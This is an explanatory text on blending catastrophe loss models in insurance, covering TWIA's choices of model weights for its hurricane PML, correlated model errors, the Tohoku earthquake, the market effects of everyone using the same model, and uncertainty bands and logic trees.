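Each expert first answers test questions whose answers only the organiser knows. For hurricanes, these might concern the peak gust at a certain station or the share of roofs damaged in a certain town. The experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each quantity. Over many questions, 5% of the true values should fall below an expert's 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th and the 95th, and 5% above the 95th.

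The method gives each expert two scores. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose percentiles were right would miss by at least as much through bad luck. With N questions, the test statistic is:

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the expected share of answers in each of the four ranges and sᵢ is the actual share. The method compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The information score is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the calibration and information scores, and the method can drop any expert whose calibration score is below a cut-off.

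Suppose two experts, Anna and Ben, each answer 20 questions. Two true values fall below Anna's 5th percentile, two fall above her 95th, and eight fall in each of the two middle ranges. For Ben, the counts from lowest range to highest are four, six, six and four. Anna's calibration score is 0.62, while Ben's is 0.006 because too many true values fall outside his 5th and 95th percentiles. If Ben's ranges are narrow enough to earn him twice Anna's information score, the products of their calibration and information scores are in the ratio 0.62 to 0.012, and Anna still gets 98% of the weight.

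This is better than giving the most weight to the most senior or most confident person. An insurer could also score the models themselves this way, if the models give ranges for quantities that their developers haven't already used. The tail is again a problem, because the test questions must have known answers and so mostly concern ordinary storms. Skill on those may not carry over to the 1-in-200 loss. Researchers also disagree about how much of the advantage over equal weights remains on questions that weren't used for scoring. The method seems most useful for narrow questions, such as how strongly a warm Atlantic affects landfall rates, and less useful for asking someone to weight two vendors' whole models.

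### Full weight on one model

TWIA gave RMS a weight of 100% in 2023. Using a single model is cheaper, and it can be the right choice if validation clearly favours that model or if the others leave out an important source of loss.

If weights are read as probabilities, though, a weight of 100% means that the other models have no chance of being right. Using a single model also makes the result depend heavily on the choice of vendor. With 15% for expenses, TWIA's 2026 PML would be $4,444m using RMS alone, which is 3% above the board's figure. It would be 24% above that figure using Verisk alone and 13% below it using Cotality alone.

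### How the Texas board chose

For 2024, the TWIA board weighted the RMS model at 75% and the Verisk model at 25%, and set a 1-in-100 PML of $6.5 billion, $2 billion more than the year before (Insurance Journal, *TWIA Board Votes to Increase PML to $6.5B in 2024*, 2024).

According to the minutes, board member Esther Grossman said in February 2025 that she didn't want Texas to end up underfunded like California, and asked which models the staff and Aon recommended. Murphy replied that AIR (Verisk) and RMS were older and the most accepted. Grossman proposed equal weights, but her proposal failed by three votes to two. Tim Garrett then proposed 50% for Impact Forecasting and 25% each for RMS and CoreLogic, and all five members voted in favour.

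Neither the minutes nor the public announcement, TWIA (2025), gives a reason for these weights. One of the two models that Murphy had just called the most accepted received no weight, and the model with the lowest result received half the weight. Including expenses, the new weights produced a PML of $6,227m, compared with $6,863m under equal weights and $7,404m under the 2024 weights. TWIA's required funding therefore fell by about 4% from the year before, although its exposure had grown by 19%.

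The procedure changed for 2026. A new law let the state's insurance commissioner adopt or approve a method by 1 February, so TWIA had to choose its weights before it had the final model results. The committee's chair, Debbie King, told the board that members wanted to examine the method rather than pick a number. Aon had assured them that all four models suited TWIA's business, and they felt that all four were valid. Members also wanted to avoid both the highest and the lowest figures, according to Artemis' *TWIA committee recommends model weights to set PML* (2025), a trade news report. The committee gave the highest and lowest models 20% each and the middle two 30% each, with one member abstaining.

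When the board discussed the recommendation in November 2025, Rolando Rubiano said TWIA needed to keep premiums down and reinsurance was part of the cost. David Durden, the general manager, said the board had to decide on a reasonable way to consider risk. The board adopted the rule unanimously. The state insurance department reviewed it and did not impose a method of its own.

The table applies each year's weights to the same 2026 results:

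| Rule | 1-in-50 loss ($m) | With 15% for expenses ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021: half RMS, half Verisk | 4,259 | 4,898 |
| 2022: all four equally | 3,778 | 4,344 |
| 2023: RMS only | 3,864 | 4,444 |
| 2024: 75% RMS, 25% Verisk | 4,062 | 4,671 |
| 2025: 50% Impact Forecasting, 25% RMS, 25% Cotality | 3,452 | 3,970 |
| 2026: 20% highest and lowest, 30% middle two | 3,744 | 4,305 |
| Highest model only (Verisk) | 4,653 | 5,351 |

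The committee debated the weights at length, but they change the result by only $39m compared with equal weights. Artemis reported that one committee member said expenses were running slightly above 16%. Each extra percentage point of expenses adds $37m. Using long-term hurricane rates had a much larger effect, since the same weights with near-term rates give $4,621m, which is $316m more.

Other funding covers the first $2 billion of losses, so a higher PML increases the need for reinsurance by a larger percentage. Using the highest model alone would raise the PML by 24% and the amount above $2 billion by 45%. TWIA planned to have $2.28 billion of reinsurance for 2026 (TWIA, 2026). In 2025, it paid about 9.9% of the amount of cover. At that rate, the extra $1.046 billion of cover would cost about $104 million a year, though cover for rarer losses is usually cheaper.

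Weighting by rank prevents anyone from favouring a particular vendor, but a model's rank does not measure its credibility. Cotality has the lowest 1-in-50 loss and Impact Forecasting has the lowest 1-in-100 loss, so applying the rule separately at each return period would change their weights for no good reason. The rule also gives limited protection against outliers. If Verisk's result doubled, the blend would rise by 25%, whereas the average of the middle two models would stay at $3,608m.

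Favouring models with mid-range loss estimates also assumes that the model with the highest estimates is as likely to be wrong as the one with the lowest. TWIA's experience gives some reason to doubt this. On Aon's figures, a repeat of Hurricane Ike would cost $4,250m before expenses, which is above the blended 1-in-50 loss and far above both models' estimates for that storm.

The 2026 state filing mistakenly calls the blend of $3,743,571,776 a "one-in-100-year" loss in one place. That figure is the 1-in-50 blend, since applying the stated weights to the four 1-in-50 results gives the same amount to the dollar. The board papers give the 1-in-100 blend as $6,145m, or $7,067m with expenses. The wording nearly matches the 2025 filing, so somebody probably copied the sentence without updating it. A reader who relied on it would think that TWIA had arranged funding for a 1-in-100-year loss, when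 it had arranged funding for a 1-in-50-year loss.

### Florida and the rating agencies

The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, a state-run reinsurer, averaged the results of Verisk and Moody's for 2026. In its slides for the Texas committee, Aon described the fund as giving more weight to the middle models than to the highest and lowest, with weights of 15%, 35%, 35% and 15% as an example. That description doesn't fit the fund's 2026 approach, because two models have no middle. An equal average of Verisk and Moody's would give TWIA a PML of $4,898m, 14% above the figure its board chose.

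Rating agencies care about the weights because a lower PML makes an insurer look better capitalised. AM Best has in the past used a straight average of the models' results as a baseline, leaving the insurer to justify any other weights. S&P has raised concerns about model shopping, the practice of choosing a model or a set of weights based on the result it produces.

### Governance and model shopping

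Model shopping is hard to prove from the outside. TWIA's 2025 weights produce the lowest PML of the six rules it has used, but the board may simply have thought that Verisk's results were too high. Nobody can tell without a recorded reason. Texas requires TWIA to disclose the models, their versions and settings, each model's result, the weights and any adjustments, but not the reason for the weights. This disclosure is unusually open, and it makes all the recalculations above possible.

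Choosing the weights before seeing the results should make it harder to pick them for the PML they produce. In the Texas case this helped less than it seems, because the committee already had recent results from all four models. The models ranked in the same order in October as in the final run, and the day after the committee met, Artemis calculated a PML of $4.32 billion, within 0.4% of the final figure. (Its article names RMS as one of the two models with a 20% weight, but its total matches the correct weights.) The members also knew what reinsurance would cost. *TWIA Board approve new catastrophe model weights* (Artemis, 2025) reports that TWIA's 2026 budget allowed $237 million for it, assuming a PML between $4 billion and $4.5 billion. A rule that stayed in place for several years would be harder to choose for its result, since nobody could know whether it would raise or lower later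 PMLs.

Texas also limits one conflict of interest. TWIA can't buy this reinsurance through a broker that helped run the models behind the PML, so Aon runs the models and another broker, Gallagher Re, arranges the cover. This prevents a broker from recommending a high PML to sell more reinsurance. Aon still has some interest in the weights, since Impact Forecasting is its model.

TWIA says in its *Residential Property Rate Level Review* (2025) that it has not directly verified the accuracy of the four models. To comply with the US actuarial standard on catastrophe modelling, it relies on the vendors' documents and their submissions to Florida's hurricane commission. That is understandable for an organisation of its size, but it gives the board little basis for preferring one model to another.

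New model versions need their own controls, because they can change the blended loss even when the weights stay fixed. Aon ran the old and new versions on the same buildings. Cotality's 1-in-100 loss fell by 9% and RMS's by 6%, while Verisk's rose by 0.5%. The blended loss fell by 4% with the 2025 weights. An insurer that only compared this year's PML with last year's could easily mistake the effect of a new model version for a change in its portfolio.

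An insurer that weights the same models differently for different uses should have to explain why in writing. In 2025, TWIA gave Verisk a quarter of the model weight in its commercial rate review and none in its PML. This could be justified, because a model can estimate average losses well and tail losses poorly. Whenever an insurer changes its weights, it should also report the PML under the old weights and ask whether it would have accepted the same argument for the change if the new weights had raised the PML.

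## Errors that blending cannot average away

Blending reduces error only if the models' mistakes partly cancel out, whatever weights an insurer chooses. Guy Carpenter recommends using several models partly on the grounds that vendors' different mathematical forms and assumptions produce independent errors, which offset one another. But vendors study the same past disasters and read the same research, so they probably share some mistakes.

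### The effective number of models

Suppose an insurer averages n equally accurate models. Each model's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation r. The sum of the errors has variance nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ², and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

Var(average) = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n = rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n

The term (1 − r)σ²/n comes from the models' separate errors and shrinks as the insurer adds models. The term rσ² comes from the error they share and stays the same however many models the insurer uses.

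An average of k independent models would have variance σ²/k. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of models:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Models in the blend | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| No limit | No limit | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

With r = 0.7, four models are worth about 1.3 independent ones. Averaging them cuts the standard deviation of the error by 12%, compared with 50% for four independent models.

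The true value of r is hard to find because it depends on errors about losses that have mostly not happened. The four Texas hurricanes in the previous section give a rough idea. Verisk's and RMS's estimates were both too low for Ike and both too high for Rita and Laura, and their logarithmic errors across the four storms have a correlation of about 0.9. Four storms is a small sample, and the correlation probably overstates the shared model error, because luck in a storm's damage or a mistake in the estimate of its actual cost makes both models look wrong in the same direction.

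Correlation also makes the gap between models a poor guide to their accuracy, because a shared error moves them all together. Suppose four models' estimates have a standard deviation of 20% around their average. An insurer that assumes the models' errors are independent divides 20% by √4 and puts the error of the average at 10%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the spread reflects only 30% of each model's error variance. Each model's error is then 20%/√0.3, or 37%, and the error of the average is 32%.

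### Where shared errors come from

The short historical record is probably the largest source of these errors. Guy Carpenter calls it the main cause of uncertainty and acknowledges that using several models can't overcome it, although vendors interpret the record differently. Vendors also rely on the same published science, such as official earthquake hazard maps.

The models also share any errors in the insurer's building data, because they all use the same file. If the file understates rebuilding costs by 20%, every model's losses before policy terms will be about 20% too low.

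Vendors can also compare their results with competitors' results, for example in the figures that Florida publishes. A vendor whose modeled losses are far from the others has more commercial reason to look for a mistake than a vendor in the middle. Some of the resulting changes will fix real mistakes, but models could also converge without any new evidence about the risk. It is hard to tell how strong this effect is.

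### The 2011 Tohoku earthquake

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake of about magnitude 9 struck off north-east Japan. The earthquake and its tsunami killed nearly 20,000 people and caused more than $300 billion of damage, according to *Tohoku earthquake* (Kagan and Jackson, 2011), which gives the official hazard map's maximum for the area as about magnitude 7.7. In Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine's *Aftershocks and the lessons learned* (2013), an earthquake specialist at the vendor EQECAT gave the official maximum for the Japan Trench, the source of the earthquake, as 8.4.

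Both figures were far too low. Seismic moment measures an earthquake's size from the area of fault that slips and how far it slips, and it doubles with every 0.2 of magnitude. A magnitude 9.0 earthquake therefore has about 8 times the moment of an 8.4 and 90 times that of a 7.7. EQECAT based its model on the national maps but raised the maximum to 8.75, and an earthquake of that magnitude still has less than half the moment of a 9.0.

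If every model gives an event a rate of zero, every blend of those models does too, whatever the weights. PropertyCasualty360 reported in *Cat Modelers Reassess Quake Tsunami Risks After Japan Event* (2011) that all three main vendors called the Japan earthquake unexpected and said no one had thought one of that magnitude was possible.

The claim that no one had thought it possible is too strong. Kagan and Jackson list several estimates published before 2011 that put the upper limit for such faults between 8.5 and 9.6. Some of these come from comparing how fast tectonic plates move with how much movement past earthquakes account for. If ordinary earthquakes account for too little, rare and very large ones must make up the difference. Kagan and Jackson made several of the estimates themselves, so they aren't neutral judges of who should have known. However, historians also knew of an earthquake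 in 869 with a tsunami of about the same size, but the official maps left it out.

The lack of a similar earthquake in the more recent record was weak evidence against such earthquakes. Moody's *A Lookback at the 2011 Great East Japan Tohoku Earthquake* says the 450-year record for the Japan Trench contained nothing comparable. Kagan and Jackson estimate that magnitude 9 earthquakes occur there about once every 350 years. If they occur independently at that rate, the chance of none in 450 years is exp(−450/350), or 28%.

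So some research had included the event, but it was missing from the consensus behind the models. If an insurer had added a dissenting model with the 350-year rate and given it a weight of 10%, the blended rate would have been 1 in 3,500 a year, too low to have much effect on a 1-in-200 loss.

In *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (Shen-Tu and Mahdyiar, 2011), two AIR scientists argue that the magnitude of the Tohoku earthquake was a surprise but the size of the loss was not. AIR is a vendor describing its own model, but the claim is plausible for a national portfolio because a smaller earthquake near Tokyo could cost as much. The claim would be less reassuring to an insurer with most of its policies on the Tohoku coast.

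### Losses that no model covers

A model can include an earthquake and still omit much of the damage it causes. According to Latchman (2014), no widely available vendor model covered tsunami losses in Japan in 2011, and no commercial model existed for that year's floods in Thailand. The models for Japan also left out damage to nuclear plants. In 2013, AIR updated its Japan model to include tsunami and liquefaction, in which shaking makes wet ground behave like a liquid.

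Insurers often call the less familiar sources of loss secondary perils, a term unrelated to secondary uncertainty. ClimateWise, an insurance industry group, includes in this category perils that follow from another event and perils that fewer models cover. Many models now exist for floods and wildfires, but coverage varies by country. The Royal Gazette reports that Bermuda's regulator sees storms, floods and wildfires as increasingly important causes of catastrophe losses.

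Vendors first build models for places where they expect large losses. Milliman's *Catastrophe models* points out that supposed "cold spots" can also produce large insured losses, as happened in the Christchurch earthquakes in New Zealand. If neither of two vendors models a place, comparing their results won't reveal the gap.

### When the whole market uses the same model

A mistaken model threatens the capital of any insurer that uses it, and the harm to the market also depends on how many insurers use it. If any model has a 10% chance of containing a mistake that bankrupts its users, four insurers that use the same model have a 10% chance of all failing. If each uses a different model and the mistakes are independent, that chance is 1 in 10,000. Each insurer's own chance of failure is 10% in both cases, so no single firm has a reason to care about the difference. Customers are better off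 when the models differ, because the surviving insurers can keep offering cover.

Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer (2021), in *A simulation of the insurance industry*, studied this with an agent-based simulation, in which many simulated firms follow simple rules and affect one another. The simulation starts with 20 insurers and four reinsurers, and firms can enter, leave or go bankrupt. The firms cover up to 20,000 properties in four regions, and each region has a catastrophe about once every 33 years. In the standard setting, a firm takes on new business only if its capital is at least twice its estimated 1-in-200 loss in its riskiest region.

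Every firm uses one catastrophe model. As Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer (2019) explain in a preprint of the paper, each model underestimates the risk in one region and overestimates it in the other three. The models are therefore equally accurate but fail in different places. The researchers varied the number of models in use from one to four and ran each setting 400 times. The catastrophes differed from run to run, but all four settings faced the same 400 sequences of them. The table counts the events in which more than 10% of firms went bankrupt:

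| Models in use | Standard setting | Without reinsurance | Half the capital margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,212 | 4,385 | 22,486 |
| 2 | 3,013 | 2,453 | 16,137 |
| 3 | 1,981 | 1,686 | 12,419 |
| 4 | 1,561 | 1,229 | 10,323 |

Going from one model to four cut these large events by 63% in the standard setting. The total number of bankruptcy events barely changed, so the main effect was to make firms less likely to fail together. The number of uninsured properties also fell by about half.

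Capital mattered even more than model variety. A market with four models and half the margin had more than twice as many large events as a single-model market with the full margin. But holding twice as much capital is expensive.

The paper describes the simulation as an "entirely hypothetical world", and its design favours diversity because no two models underestimate the same region. In reality, the vendors all missed the Tohoku earthquake, so adding another vendor would probably help a real market less than the table suggests.

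The result also doesn't show that firms should blend, because each simulated firm uses a single model and the benefit comes from different firms using different ones. If every insurer adopted the same four-model blend, each would have some protection against one vendor's mistake, but any error left in the blend would affect them all at once.

Real insurers seem to be moving towards single models. Heinrich and colleagues cite surveys by the Bermuda Monetary Authority, the island's financial regulator, in which the share of firms using only one vendor model rose from 39% in 2011 to 59% in 2017. Later figures cover the models firms use to add up their exposure, so they may not be comparable with the earlier ones. On that measure, the share of legal entities using more than one model fell from 28.6% in 2020 (Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine, *AIR and RMS dominate modelling among Bermuda reinsurers*)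 to 13.3% in 2024 (Bermuda Monetary Authority, *Catastrophe Risk Modelling 2024 Report*, 2025). In-house models, which 41.3% of legal entities used in 2024, may restore some variety.

Regulators have responded cautiously. Cundy reports in *Regulators should encourage cat model diversity, says Oxford University study* that the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority includes models from outside the dominant vendors in its stress tests, to see whether insurers rely too heavily on one vendor. The EU's insurance authority replied to the Oxford study that the quality of models matters as well as their number, which is fair because adding a bad model also increases diversity.

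### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a way to think about errors that no model on the list contains. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster really gives its probability on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the disaster, its overall probability is:

P(X) = P(X given the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(X given it is flawed) × P(flawed)

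In one example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's estimate, so the estimate itself adds very little to the total probability.

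The formula in effect adds one more "model" for the case where all the insurer's models are wrong. Frequency blending uses the same kind of sum but gives that case zero probability.

Flaws are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is probably higher. They distinguish flaws in the theory, the model and the calculations. At least two of these affected the modelling of Tohoku. Kagan and Jackson blame the theory that each segment of a fault produces earthquakes of a limited, characteristic size, and the vendors' models left out the tsunami.

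A second model helps if its flaws are independent of the first's. If two models each have a 10% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1% if the flaws are independent, but 7.3% if they have a correlation of 0.7. With that much correlation, the second model adds little protection.

The obvious objection is that nobody knows the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. Suppose all of an insurer's models put a certain loss at 1 in 100,000 a year, and the insurer thinks there is a 2% chance that they share a serious flaw. The answer depends almost entirely on the unknown number:

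| Yearly probability if the models are flawed | Overall yearly probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 34,000 |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 4,800 |
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 500 |

Ord and colleagues accept that accurate values are rarely available, but argue that crude ones are enough to change how people read a tiny estimate. They also argue that almost any alternative to an extremely small estimate is higher, which answers the objection that a flaw could just as easily mean the risk is lower. For a loss with a 10% chance, the correction usually makes little difference.

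This seems a good reason to distrust tiny probabilities, but it doesn't provide better estimates. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites an extreme example, a physicist's spoken estimate that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰. The formula shows that such a figure is a poor guide to the overall risk, but someone could also use the formula to make any imagined disaster look worrying by choosing a high value for the unknown term.

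Evidence from outside the argument can limit that choice. Before 2011, four earthquakes of magnitude 9 or more had struck in about a century. If these were spread evenly over the 18 subduction zones (where one plate slides beneath another) that Kagan and Jackson examine, each zone would have one every 450 years. This estimate is crude because the zones differ in length, but it would have given an insurer a reasonable starting value for Japan in case the official view was wrong. No such record exists for a disaster that has never happened anywhere.

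### Stress tests, loadings and exposure limits

A stress test estimates what a given disaster would cost, but not how likely it is. An insurer with $800m of cover near a coast might assume that it loses half of that, $400m, in a tsunami, and check whether it could pay. The test requires only a map and the insurer's list of policies.

A stress test is less independent if the insurer calculates the loss with its usual model. If that model leaves out tsunami damage, for example, the test will too. Bermuda prescribes stress tests for some insurers, but the losses come from proprietary or vendor models, according to the Bermuda Monetary Authority's *2024 Capital and Solvency Return Stress/Scenario Analysis* (2024).

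A loading is an amount the insurer adds for losses outside the model. Latchman lists four ways to estimate one, taken from a guide by the Association of British Insurers: expert judgement, statistics on past losses, maps of exposure, and extending an existing model. Chhabra (2014), of Hanover Insurance, argues that even a rudimentary estimate is better than none, and that insurers should spend more effort on large risks that they can act on.

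A percentage loading on modelled losses adds nothing where the modelled loss is zero, as for a Thai flood in 2011, and it can understate the tail. Suppose the five-event insurer from the earlier examples, with every loss at its mean, adds an unmodelled event with a rate of 0.004 and a loss of $700m. Its AAL rises from $20m to $22.8m, and its 1-in-200 loss rises from $500m to $700m. Adding 14% to every modelled loss instead gives the same AAL but a 1-in-200 loss of $570m.

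Exposure limits are the only one of these responses that reduces the insurer's possible loss. An insurer can exclude a peril, cover only named perils, or cap the total amount it insures in an area. If its policies in a coastal zone can pay at most $300m in total, no tsunami there can cost it more than that in claims, however wrong the models are. The insurer gives up premiums, and customers bear any excluded losses themselves.

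The limit has to apply to the amount insured. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has a 2026 guideline that a syndicate's 1-in-500 claims should not exceed 135% of its 1-in-200 claims. Both figures come from models, so a portfolio could meet it and still face a much larger loss from an event the models omit.

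## Showing model uncertainty around a loss curve

A blended curve gives the insurer's chance of exceeding a given loss next year, but a manager who sees only that curve can't tell whether the models behind it agreed. If two equally weighted models both give a 1% yearly chance of a loss above $500m, the blended probability is 1%. It is also 1% if one model gives 0.1% and the other gives 1.9%.

An analyst can show how the models disagree by drawing one curve for each model. The other common choice is to draw a central curve with a band around it, such as the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the models' curves.

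### Separate curves and bands

Plotting each model's curve separately preserves the most information. A reader can see which vendor's losses are highest, how far apart the curves are at each return period and where they cross. But unless the analyst also shows the weights, a model with a weight of 5% looks as important as one with 60%. The chart also becomes unreadable with more than perhaps a dozen curves.

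A band can summarise any number of curves, but the reader no longer knows which points belong to the same model. Suppose Insurers X and Y each have at most one catastrophe a year, which costs either $200m or $600m. Each insurer uses two equally weighted models:

| Insurer and model | Chance of a loss of $200m or more | Chance of a $600m loss | Average annual loss (AAL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Model A | 10% | 2% | $28m |
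| X, Model B | 6% | 0.5% | $14m |
| Y, Model C | 10% | 0.5% | $22m |
| Y, Model D | 6% | 2% | $20m |

Both insurers have the same averaged curve and the same band around it. The curve gives an 8% chance of losing at least $200m and a 1.25% chance of losing $600m. But Insurer X's models give AALs that differ by a factor of two, while Insurer Y's give nearly the same AAL because their curves cross. The upper edge of the band gives an AAL of $28m for both insurers, although neither of Insurer Y's models gives more than $22m.

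### How to build a band

To build a band, the analyst picks one value for every uncertain part of the model and calculates a loss curve. The analyst repeats this hundreds or thousands of times with other values. Then, at each loss amount, the analyst sorts the probabilities from all the curves and reads off the chosen percentiles.

Miller built his hurricane bands from 361 curves, combining 19 possible values for the average number of hurricanes a year with 19 versions of the loss per hurricane. Because the curves could cross, he sorted them separately at each loss amount. The upper edge of a band may therefore follow one curve at $1bn and a different one at $2bn.

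He used a different order for the expected loss on a catastrophe bond, which depends on a range of points on the curve. He calculated the expected loss on each of 9,500 complete curves and then sorted the results. This order is right for any figure that depends on more than one point. For Insurer Y, it would give an AAL between $20m and $22m.

A percentile curve, such as the 95th, is the same whether the analyst sorts probabilities at each loss or losses at each probability. The mean curve depends on whether the analyst averages probabilities or losses, which is why frequency and severity blends differ. The label for a mean curve on a chart should include which of the two the analyst averaged.

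The "Uncertainty Bands" in Verisk's Touchstone software show only secondary uncertainty. They are the percentiles of each event's loss mentioned earlier, and the event rates stay fixed, so the bands are no wider when the rates are poorly known. Verisk suggests the higher percentiles especially for high-value portfolios with only a few risks, which makes sense because random variation in an event's loss matters most when there are few buildings to average over.

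### Logic trees for Californian earthquakes

Earthquake scientists have the most developed method for building such bands, the logic tree. It lists the scientific choices a modeller has to make, the credible options for each, and a weight for each option. A path through the tree takes one option for every choice and so defines a complete model. The model's weight is the product of the weights along the path.

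UCERF3, the third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast, is a model of the state's faults and how often they rupture. Its time-dependent version, which accounts for how long ago each fault last ruptured, has eight choices and 5,760 paths. Porter, Milner and Field (2024), in *Trimming the UCERF3-TD Logic Tree*, add three choices about how the ground shakes, which brings the total to 172,800. These are five of the 11 choices:

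| Choice | Options | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| How fast each fault slips | Four models | 30%, 30%, 30%, 10% |
| Earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more per year | 6.5, 7.9 or 9.6 | 10%, 60%, 30% |
| Largest magnitude away from mapped faults | 7.3, 7.6 or 7.9 | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| Equation for ground shaking | Five published equations | 22% for four of them, 12% for one |
| Extra uncertainty about ground shaking | Low, medium or high | 18.5%, 63%, 18.5% |

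Even the most heavily weighted of the 172,800 models has a weight of only 0.01%.

For a single site, each path gives a hazard curve, which shows how often the shaking exceeds each level. The weighted average of these curves at each level gives the mean hazard curve, and sorting their values at each level gives the percentile curves. Users can download the time-independent version of UCERF3 as the full tree or as a branch-averaged model, which *Third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast (UCERF3) Fault System Solutions* describes as a quick approximation to the mean hazard. The branch-averaged model is enough for someone who needs only a mean loss, but an uncertainty band requires the full tree.

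Porter and colleagues calculated a curve of repair costs for every path, using a portfolio of houses like the one that the California Earthquake Authority insures, with a replacement cost of $483 billion. Each curve already includes the spread of losses within an earthquake, so the differences between curves come only from the scientific choices. At a fixed return period, the losses span about a factor of ten, or a factor of three or more either side of the middle. If the central estimate of a 1-in-250 loss were $10 billion, the range would run from about $3 billion to $30 billion.

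The AAL is uncertain too. *Assessing the value of removing earthquake-hazard-related epistemic uncertainties* (Field, Milner and Porter, 2020) estimates California's mean AAL at $3.94 billion and the most likely value at about $3.25 billion, 17.5% lower. It gives a 78% chance that the true AAL is more than 10% away from the mean, and a 5% chance that it differs from the mean by a factor of 2.1.

Most of the 11 choices had little effect on large losses. Porter and colleagues tried fixing each choice at a single option and checked whether the distribution of the 1-in-250 loss changed. They kept the change that made the least difference, then repeated the test on the smaller tree. They stopped when any further cut would have failed a statistical test or moved the mean or the relative spread by more than 5%. Only two choices remained, the equation for ground shaking and the extra uncertainty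 about it, so 15 models could replace 172,800.

This probably explains why a project by SCEC, an earthquake research centre in California, found only modest variation in the state's annualised loss. The project compared fault models and earthquake forecasts across 11 runs. A band based on those runs would have looked reassuringly narrow because the comparison left out an important source of disagreement.

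The extra-uncertainty choice, the most important branch in the tree, is meant to account for shared errors. The teams behind the five equations worked together and used many of the same analyses and simulations. The low, medium and high options therefore widen the band, but the amount of widening is a matter of judgement. Porter and colleagues report a concern that this choice is badly formulated and may have an unjustified influence on the results.

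### Why the mean can lie above most of the models

Suppose that nine of ten equally weighted branches give a loss a probability of 0.01% a year and the tenth gives it 1%. The mean is (9 × 0.01% + 1%)/10 = 0.109%, which is almost 11 times the figure from the other nine branches, and more than 90% of it comes from the tenth.

The same thing happens more gradually when the models' probabilities are spread out. The table is based on the assumption that they follow a lognormal distribution, a skewed distribution in which a value is as likely to be too high by a factor of five as too low by the same factor.

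| About two thirds of models are within this factor of the median | Mean divided by median | Share of models below the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 64% |
| 5 | 3.7 | 79% |
| 10 | 14 | 88% |

Models usually disagree by larger factors about rarer losses, because there is less evidence to constrain them. As the return period gets longer, the mean curve therefore tends to move towards the upper edge of the band. This happens because no model's probability can fall below zero, which is also why a frequency blend has a high tail. The effect can look like a mistake on a chart.

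### Whether to use the mean or a percentile

Earthquake specialists have disagreed about which curve to use for decisions. In Earthquake Spectra in 2005, Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer argued for percentiles because a few extreme branches can control the mean at very low probabilities. They also wanted decision-makers to choose a level of confidence explicitly. Robin McGuire, Allin Cornell and Gabriel Toro replied in the same journal, arguing for the mean because it combines everything the experts believe into the single probability needed to compare expected costs and benefits.

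The objection about extreme branches is correct, but percentiles have a similar problem. The table varies the weight on the 1% branch in the example above and leaves the other branches at 0.01%:

| Weight on the 1% branch | Mean | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.050% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 6% | 0.069% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10% | 0.109% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 20% | 0.208% | 0.01% | 1% |

The mean rises steadily with the weight on the pessimistic branch. The 95th percentile jumps by a factor of 100 when that weight goes from 4% to 6%, a smaller difference than experts can reliably judge. The median doesn't change until the weight reaches half, so an insurer that relied on the median would ignore a 10% chance that a "1-in-10,000" loss is really a 1-in-100 loss.

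The mean seems right for a decision about next year, such as whether the chance of ruin is acceptable. A percentile is more useful for checking whether a limit holds even if the pessimistic models are correct. Suppose a regulator wants the chance of ruin to be below 0.5% a year. With ten equally weighted branches, the mean of 0.109% is well below this limit, but it doesn't show the 10% chance that the true figure is 1%, twice the limit, which the regulator would want to know about.

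A high percentile is not always the prudent choice, because the extra reinsurance costs money. Reinsurance can take up half of an insurer's annual budget, according to Porter and colleagues, so an insurer that buys three times as much as it needs has to double its premiums and may lose its customers. But an insurer that buys a third of what it needs may be unable to pay claims.

### What Florida requires modellers to disclose

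Florida is unusual in making hurricane modellers publish their uncertainty. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025) requires each modeller to assess the uncertainty in its average losses and probable maximum losses (PMLs), using confidence intervals or another scientific method.

On one form, the modeller reports the expected loss and the 10% and 90% loss levels at eight return periods from 5 to 1,000 years. These are reported for the year's largest event and for the year's total, using two sets of insured buildings. Another form covers losses at return periods of up to 10,000 years but has no columns for an interval, so the most uncertain figures appear without one.

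The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile covers 80% of a distribution, while the older Florida figures compared earlier were 95% intervals. The newer 80% intervals could therefore look narrower even if the underlying uncertainty had not changed.

Modellers must also vary their inputs together and work out how much of the variance in losses comes from each one. The commission distinguishes this from a sensitivity analysis, which measures how strongly each input affects the losses. An input with a strong effect may add little uncertainty if the modeller knows its value well.

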